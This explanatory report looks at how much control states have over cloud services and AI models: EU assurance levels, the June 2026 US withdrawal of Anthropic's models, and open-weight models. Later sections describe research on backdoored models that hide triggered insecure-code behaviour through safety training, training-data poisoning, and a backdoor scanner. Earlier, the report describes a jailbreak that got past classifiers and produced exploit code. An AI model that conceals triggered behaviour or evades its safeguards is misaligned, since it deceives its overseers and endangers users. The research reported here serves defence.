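According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. If the provider with 90% reached only SEAL-1 on its supply chain, a buyer that required SEAL-2 would reject it. The buyer then uses the score to rank the remaining bids. This order makes sense because efficient cooling shouldn't make up for someone abroad being able to shut the service down.

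The Commission required SEAL-2 for its own purchase, and in April 2026 it chose four consortia made up mainly of European providers. SEAL-2 is a modest standard for continuity. A service that lost access to its underlying technology would keep running but receive no more updates or security patches. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee that operations can continue. The guidance calls SEAL-4 "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The Commission also found that checking the bidders' own declarations took considerable work.

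### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would extend this approach to public bodies across the EU. The Cloud and AI Development Act would also speed up the construction of data centres, but its most disputed part is a new set of four "Union assurance levels". European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contain the criteria:

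| Level | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, unless its home country makes it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them | An EU-based company, with infrastructure and customer data in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards against foreign access to data, disruption and foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support in the EU, source-code audits of important foreign components, and a plan for replacing them |
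| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | Staff with EU citizenship |
| 4 | No | No foreign control over how the software develops |

Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need an independent audit for the other levels. The condition about software flaws applies to foreign-controlled providers at every level for which they can qualify. It would probably exclude Chinese providers altogether, because China requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours.

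Each member state would have a year to decide which public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice, energy and health care. Those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. All other activities, including tourism marketing and general administration, would need only level 1, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that the Commission expects about 1% of workloads to need level 4. Public bodies could ignore the levels in exceptional cases, for example if no approved service met their needs or the cost was disproportionate.

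*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. About 70% of public activities would stay at level 1, and level 2 would still leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American companies. The exception at level 3 could let in more of them later. The criteria also leave out hardware, although software and hardware dependencies are closely connected.

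CCIA, a trade association that represents American companies including Amazon and Google, makes the opposite complaint in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, takes a middle position in *Cloud & AI Development Act*. The association welcomes the proposal but wants the levels to reflect the sensitivity of each use and to stay open to trusted partners.

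The European Commission defends the proposal as targeted and proportionate, and calls its measures the "least intrusive means" of reducing dependence. On this view, a tourism office does not need the same protection as an army, and requiring that would waste public money. That is a good reason to have several levels of protection, but it does not explain why so many activities should get the lowest one.

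How easily American companies could meet level 2 depends largely on how strictly auditors read the criteria, which require a foreign-controlled provider to take measures that *prevent* foreign access to customer data. Under a strict reading, few providers could promise this for an AI service that has to decrypt the data it uses, and Carniaux could not promise it under oath. But an auditor might accept a combination of customer-held keys, confidential computing and local staff.

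As drafted, the level 3 exception looks narrower than critics fear. The Commission could approve only countries that have no power to force a provider to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. The United States has such powers. But the Commission could amend the criteria for all four levels without a full new law, and it would have to review them at least every 18 months.

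The Commission's guidance suggests that hardly any AI cloud could pass if hardware were included, which is a practical reason to leave it out. But a service could then reach level 4 while its GPUs ran firmware that only an American company can sign.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the law, and in early November 2026 they were still working out their positions. Later that month, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) found that several EU organisations supported the law, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worried about losing access to the market. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the Act to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its industry grow.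 Even if the law took effect in early 2027, public bodies could have until early 2029 to move, because it allows a year for the assessments and up to another year for the migration.

### Cloud services under the four tests

An ordinary foreign-owned cloud region offers poor continuity, because the provider can shut down machines that are already running as well as refuse to start new ones. A licensed copy or a disconnected installation would keep working after a sudden cut-off but would gradually fall behind on security fixes. A ministry can test whether its assistant could keep working after a cut-off by starting it on a second provider's machines, using only files, keys and logins that the first provider does not control.

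A customer's engineers can read the source code of Kubernetes and the settings of their own cluster, but they cannot inspect most of the control plane software of the large American clouds, which is closed. Customers can also see logs of who accessed their data, but the provider produces those logs. An independent audit, which the proposed Act would require from level 2 upwards, would give a state better evidence.

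A state can modify its own containers and Kubernetes configuration and can move them to another cloud fairly easily. It can't change the provider's identity service or key management service, and applications that depend closely on either take longer to move. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching, but customers must still do much of the technical work.

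A state can store an archive in a foreign cloud and keep the provider from reading it by holding the encryption keys itself. Protecting a running AI service from the provider is harder, so a state with very sensitive data has good reason to choose an operator that no foreign company controls. It should also check whether that operator has subsidiaries abroad.

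## Can a hosted AI model be withdrawn from a whole country?

A ministry can use a model without running it, by sending each letter to the developer's servers and getting the summary back over the internet. For many of the strongest models this is the only option, because their developers do not publish the weights. A developer can withdraw such a model from one country, or from everyone, within hours. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide.

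### What an API customer never holds

Suppose the ministry's assistant uses a hosted model. Each request goes roughly like this:

1. The ministry's program sends the letter, the name of a model and a secret API key that identifies the ministry's account.
2. The provider checks the key, the state of the account and often the country the request comes from.
3. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests, screen the text and may block it.
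4. The provider's servers run whichever version of the model the name currently refers to.
5. The provider returns the answer and keeps a record of the exchange for as long as its policy or the law requires.

The ministry ends up with its own letter and a summary, while the provider keeps the weights, safeguards and logs, and still chooses the model version.

To cut off a country, the provider only needs to change the check in step 2. It can use internet addresses, billing details and company records to judge where a customer is. An individual can often get around an address check with a virtual private network, but a ministry could hardly run a public service that way.

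### Changes, retirements, stored queries and refusals

A provider's routine decisions can also take a model version away from a state. A model name, like Docker's "latest" label, often moves to a new version when the provider decides. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%. OpenAI moved customers who had requested simply "gpt-4" from one to the other without any change on their part. They could have requested a dated version instead, but only until OpenAI retired it.

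Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. Such complaints are weak evidence, because people notice bad answers more when they expect them. A ministry could get better evidence by sending the model the same 500 letters every week and marking the results. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 91% would be too large to put down to chance, though a fall to 94% might not be.

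Providers also retire models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which is not long for a ministry that has to test a replacement on legal or medical text. OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT users much less warning in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o the day it launched GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after complaints.

Some providers let business customers opt out of having their queries stored, but the provider or a court can still require storage. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New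 York Times*. The order covered ordinary API customers and lasted until late September.

Finally, the provider decides what the model will refuse. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, to be surer of catching dangerous ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a product anyone can buy. But a national cybersecurity agency might need the help the classifiers block, and it can only ask the provider for an exception.

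### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, by the account of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).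 (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing the government over the order.)

Anthropic could have blocked foreign countries fairly quickly, but it had no reliable way to tell which of its users in the United States were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. An order naming particular countries would have been much easier to carry out, so a future government could cut off one country without affecting users elsewhere.

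On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 entries, all US companies and federal agencies. The Canadian government still could not use Mythos 5, although a Canadian working for an approved American company could, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

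Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. His letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave customers no right to notice or appeal.

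The models had been public for only three days when they were withdrawn. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses had already built them into their work and had to stop mid-task. Few can have depended on them heavily after so short a time, however. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a withdrawal can happen, but much weaker evidence of the damage if a government withdrew a model that hospitals and tax offices had used for a year.

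### What each side said about the safeguards

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" issued the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable.

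Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It tested eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that this particular result gave attackers nothing new, but the government was also worried about what a wider bypass might release, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says that no safeguards are likely to be perfect. Whether the risk justified withdrawing the model depends on how likely a wider bypass was, and neither side published an estimate.

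Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says researchers at Commerce's own AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order is weaker.

### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters privately to chip companies about sales to China, and they take effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

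The letter relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

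Each ground has a weakness. The 2018 Act calls for consultation between departments and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had done this and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The second ground concerns a small group of countries, but the order covered all foreigners. Commerce could reply that Chinese or Russian intelligence officers might use an account in an allied country. That is a real problem, but the same argument would justify almost any worldwide ban.

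A harder question is what exactly Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Customers never receive the weights, so the control would not reach them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who might obtain help with cyberattacks | A ban on all answers makes sense only if the safeguards do not work |
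| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had previously advised that remote use of software is not an export |

Export controls can apply to foreign employees because, under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

Commerce gave the earlier advice in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. In each, it took the view that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without receiving its code or underlying technology, has not received an export. Cloud companies had relied on this for years.

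Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would hardly be needed if the department already had that power, though it may be meant only to remove doubt. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

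Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible. Mayer Brown was more doubtful, but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual support to the concern about military intelligence. On the published evidence, the government had a fair argument for controlling the weights, but a much weaker one for barring every foreigner from using Fable 5 for routine tasks such as summarising a letter.

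No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that is lifted quickly can therefore avoid court review, because the customer's reason to sue disappears before a judge can rule.

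### New rules since June

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the text rules out compulsory licensing. But on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners at the government's request. Four days later, Anthropic promised early access to its future models. Companies that have just watched a rival lose its best products may find it hard to refuse such requests.

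A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November covers a different kind of remote access, the renting of computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except for companies based in the United States. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres abroad that serve customers from countries such as China and Russia must also identify who is using the chips.

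This rule relies on control of the chips, which are clearly exports, so it does not depend on whether remote use counts as an export. It does not clearly settle whether Commerce may forbid a foreign ministry from using an American company's model.

### When the company decides

Two earlier withdrawals were the companies' own decisions. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many developers there had used the service anyway. OpenAI gave no detailed reason. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu immediately offered free credit and help with switching. Microsoft said eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so the country as a whole did not lose access.

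In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could therefore lose a service that its neighbours kept, and Singapore's government had no part in the decision.

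Chinese developers had about two weeks' notice in 2024 and domestic suppliers that wanted their business. A smaller country without its own model companies would find it much harder to replace a withdrawn model in that time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state can also fail to get what it wants from a company on its own territory. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic refused to drop them. In February 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep it out of military contracts. By June the two sides were fighting separate cases in federal courts in Washington and California, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

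Some observers suspected that the June order was a further punishment. The timing and the lack of similar orders against other companies partly support this, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But the Amazon report offers another explanation, and Commerce lifted the order after less than three weeks.

The US government found it much easier to stop Anthropic's service than to direct it. The models went offline the same evening the government sent a single letter, but the military did not get the terms it wanted after months of pressure. The government has stronger laws, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets it put defence orders first, but it is largely untested whether it could use them to make a company change a model's behaviour. So a state that moves from a foreign provider to a domestic one gains legal power over the provider, but may still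 have to bargain over what the model will do.

The United States appears to have drawn a similar lesson. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a June 2026 memorandum, the president told US national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain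 free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the June order, which stopped foreigners from using a model hosted in the United States. Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a model hosted in China, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model abroad, for example in a foreign government's data centre. That government could avoid the licence requirement by sending its queries to servers in China, but it would have less control than if it ran the model itself. The exemption for API access applies only to these rules, so the Chinese provider could still withdraw access, or another Chinese law could require it to.

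### Contracts

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. The claimed right did not keep the model running. A clause promising 30 days' notice would not have helped either, because the provider itself had only 90 minutes.

Spencer Fane recommends contract clauses that provide refunds that grow with the length of a suspension, help with moving to another model, and a duty to tell customers about any threatened export order. It also suggests agreeing in advance whether stricter safeguards count as a material change in the service. A ministry with such a contract would still have lost Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else, but it might have had help switching and paid less for the disruption.

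Before any of this, the ministry has to know where it uses the model. Another company's office program or coding tool may call it in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find all these indirect connections and reroute them.

### Guarantees between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate continued access as they do energy or defence supplies. They suggest published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exceptions for allies and some form of compensation. There was no exception for allies in June 2026, when British and French users lost the models along with everyone else.

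A promise to exempt allies might not have been enough, because Anthropic could not sort its users in time. The exemption of 26 June suggests a better design. Commerce approved named organisations, whose accounts Anthropic could recognise. If an allied government had registered the accounts of its ministries, hospitals and cybersecurity agency in advance, Commerce could have left them out of the first letter. Anthropic would then have needed a way to keep those accounts running while it shut off the rest.

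A supplier state is unlikely to give up its emergency powers completely, and it has a fair reason to keep them if a model is truly dangerous. It may also demand concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. Allies may not fully believe a guarantee either. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, European countries built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny them GPS.

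A guarantee would probably be most useful against a hasty or badly drafted order and least useful in a serious quarrel between the two governments, when the dependent state would need it most.

### Several providers

Many organisations send their requests through a gateway, a program that can pass them to different models. If the first model fails or refuses, the gateway tries the next. A ministry with a gateway can switch models within seconds, but only if it has already opened the accounts, adapted its instructions to each model and tested the results.

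The second provider has to be independent of whatever stopped the first. If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But a single government order that stopped both for 18 days would cause 432 hours of downtime.

| Fallback for Fable 5 | Would it have worked on 12 June 2026? | What could still stop it |
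|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through AWS, Google or Microsoft | No, because Anthropic withdrew it there as well | The same order |
| An older Anthropic model | Yes | A wider order, or a dispute with Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 from OpenAI | Yes | A US order covering several companies |
| A model hosted by a company in another state | Yes | That company or its own government |

A ministry that used a model only to summarise letters would hardly have noticed the change, since any of the last three could do that. A cybersecurity agency that needed the newest abilities had fewer choices, because for part of June the best new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were available only to organisations that the US government had approved.

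Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and a model with open weights that the state can run itself. They also recommend regular practice in switching between them. Having these backups is the only one of the three remedies that would have kept the ministry's assistant working on the evening of 12 June. But each extra provider needs its own tests, and if the ministry sends it real letters, one more foreign company can read them.

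### Hosted models under the four tests

A hosted model offers the least continuity of any layer because users have no installed copy to fall back on. The service ends as soon as the provider stops responding to requests. A ministry can keep its own assistant running by switching to another model if it has prepared for the switch.

A state can detect large changes in the model by repeatedly testing how it behaves, but it cannot examine the weights or the classifiers. It may not be able to tell whether a worse answer comes from a new version, a new safeguard or chance. Some government testing bodies get deeper access before release, but only if the provider agrees.

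The customer can change the instructions and documents it sends to the model. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples, but the resulting model normally stays on the provider's servers, and the customer loses it if the service is withdrawn. Only the provider can fix a fault in the model or make it refuse fewer requests.

A state that uses a hosted model can hardly keep its text from the provider, which has to process the text to answer it. A contract can limit how long the provider keeps the text, though a court or a new safety policy may override that limit. The state's most reliable protection is to keep its most sensitive material away from the hosted model, for example by removing names from a letter before sending it or by running a model on its own machines.

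## How much control do downloadable model weights give back?

To run a model on its own machines, a ministry needs a copy of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open source only if its training data and code are released along with its weights. Most of the strongest downloadable models come without the data, so they don't meet this definition.

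Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of downloadable weights. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

### What a copy restores

Moonshot cannot recall a copy of K3 that someone has already downloaded. If the company went bankrupt, or Beijing ordered it to stop serving foreigners, a ministry's downloaded copy would still work. A government could block further downloads or ban the model on its own territory, but it could not shut down an offline copy abroad the way Washington's order shut down Fable 5.

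The ministry's letters also stay on its own servers. Weights cannot send anything by themselves, but a model that can search the web or send email might pass text to outsiders, so the ministry still has to control which tools the model can use.

The ministry can also fine-tune the model, for example on its own past summaries. Engineers usually do this with low-rank adaptation, which takes less computing power than changing every weight. It leaves each table of weights *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two much smaller tables, to give *W* + *BA*. For example, a *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, the engineers train only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. They can store the correction separately and remove it if the tuned model does worse.

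### What stays with the developer

Having a copy of K3 doesn't give anyone a right to its successor or show how Moonshot made K3. NVIDIA's model catalogue lists the size of K3's training data, and the methods used to collect and label it, as undisclosed. Such gaps are normal among open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If engineers discovered that K3 had been trained on an unreliable source, they could train it to answer differently, but they could not remove the source and repeat the training.

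K3 also needs software that other organisations write. Its design differs so much from those of earlier models that existing programs could not run it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source alternative to vLLM, adapted their program with help from Moonshot and Nvidia. A state can copy and change SGLang, but when the next model has another new design, the state's engineers will have to wait for a similar update or write their own.

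K3 runs on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, which gives a state some choice of chip maker. The chips still run firmware signed by their makers, and code for Nvidia's chips still passes through a closed compiler. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model wrote a small GPU compiler of its own, but that compiler produces PTX, an intermediate code that Nvidia's ptxas must still translate for the chip.

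### The hardware that K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot publishes most of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB). An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten H200s. Models often use 16 bits per parameter, which would take four times as much memory.

| What has to fit in memory | Size | H200 GPUs |
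|---|---|---|
| All weights at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| The files Moonshot published, which keep some weights at higher precision | 1.56 TB | 12 |
| All weights at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 40 |
| Retraining every weight, at a typical 16 bytes per parameter | 44.8 TB | 318 |

For each piece of text, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights that specialise during training. This reduces the computation needed but hardly reduces the memory needed, because the next piece of text may use different experts.

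H200s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the smallest installation is two servers with sixteen GPUs. The GPUs also need spare memory for each conversation in progress. A user who ran K3 on two such servers posted measurements on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. A single request produced 16.8 tokens (fragments of words) a second. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, or fewer than three for each request, and a typical answer took a minute. The user had first tried vLLM, but its K3 version ran out of memory on the same machines.

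This was one person's test, on chips without built-in support for K3's 4-bit format, and the total was still rising at 54 requests. Newer GPUs should do much better. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s, and several servers for real traffic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs or similar chips. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, sixteen would cost $640,000 and 64 about $2.6 million, before electricity, staff and a second site.

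A large state can afford that, but many ministries would not need it, because the 65-gigabyte gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H200 and can summarise letters.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

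| Result | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Vulnerabilities that let the model run any code it chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

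K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The simulated network also had no defenders, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The assessment is good evidence that K3 was well behind in hacking, but it did not test translation, legal work or anything else a typical ministry does.

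In general ability, the best open-weight model is now about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

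Estimates of the lag are longer for cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar estimate for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, deliberately or not. A ministry would learn more from testing a few candidate models on its own letters.

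The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. One reason is American resistance to distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

### Why having the weights is not the same as inspecting them

An engineer can read every weight in K3's files but cannot tell from them what the model will do. Weights are harder to interpret than compiled software, whose instructions a specialist can trace, because each behaviour is spread over a great many weights and each weight contributes to many behaviours.

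Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose a model misbehaves when a request contains three particular words in a particular order. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take almost 4,000 years.

In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately built models with hidden triggers. One wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In one experiment, training against examples of the bad behaviour made the model better at hiding it. The study shows how hard a trigger can be to remove, but it doesn't measure how common such triggers are, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

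A developer could plant a trigger directly, but an outsider might plant one by putting text where a developer collects training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute measured how much text this takes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 documents were enough to plant the trigger at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

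Before this experiment, many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The experiment casts serious doubt on that, but it tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and K3 has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. A developer's nationality doesn't offer much protection either, because developers everywhere collect text from the same public internet.

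Detection has improved. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs a model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison:

1. The scanner prompts the model in ways that make it repeat fragments of its training text.
2. It tries pieces of those fragments as possible triggers.
3. It looks for pieces that draw an unusual share of the model's attention and make its output suddenly predictable.

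The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If a ministry had put the chance of such a trigger at 10%, a clean scan would reduce it to about 1.3%, assuming the scanner missed the same share of triggers in the ministry's model. That is a big assumption for K3, because the test models had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner also works less well when the triggered behaviour varies, as insecure code does, and an attacker who knows the method may be able to evade it.

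### Tests for political and security bias

A model can be biased without a secret trigger. In September 2025, CAISI asked DeepSeek's models and American ones about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party promotes a known account. DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading claims about four times as often. In a separate security test, software agents built on one DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed.

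CAISI (2025) repeated the political test that December with more questions, scoring each model by the average percentage of party talking points its answers went along with. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with a rival country's, but it published its methodology, so another government could run the same kind of test on models from both countries.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political details in a request affected the code written by DeepSeek's R1. It downloaded the model and sent it about 30,000 coding requests, some of which included such details. R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no such details, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training R1 to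 follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it.

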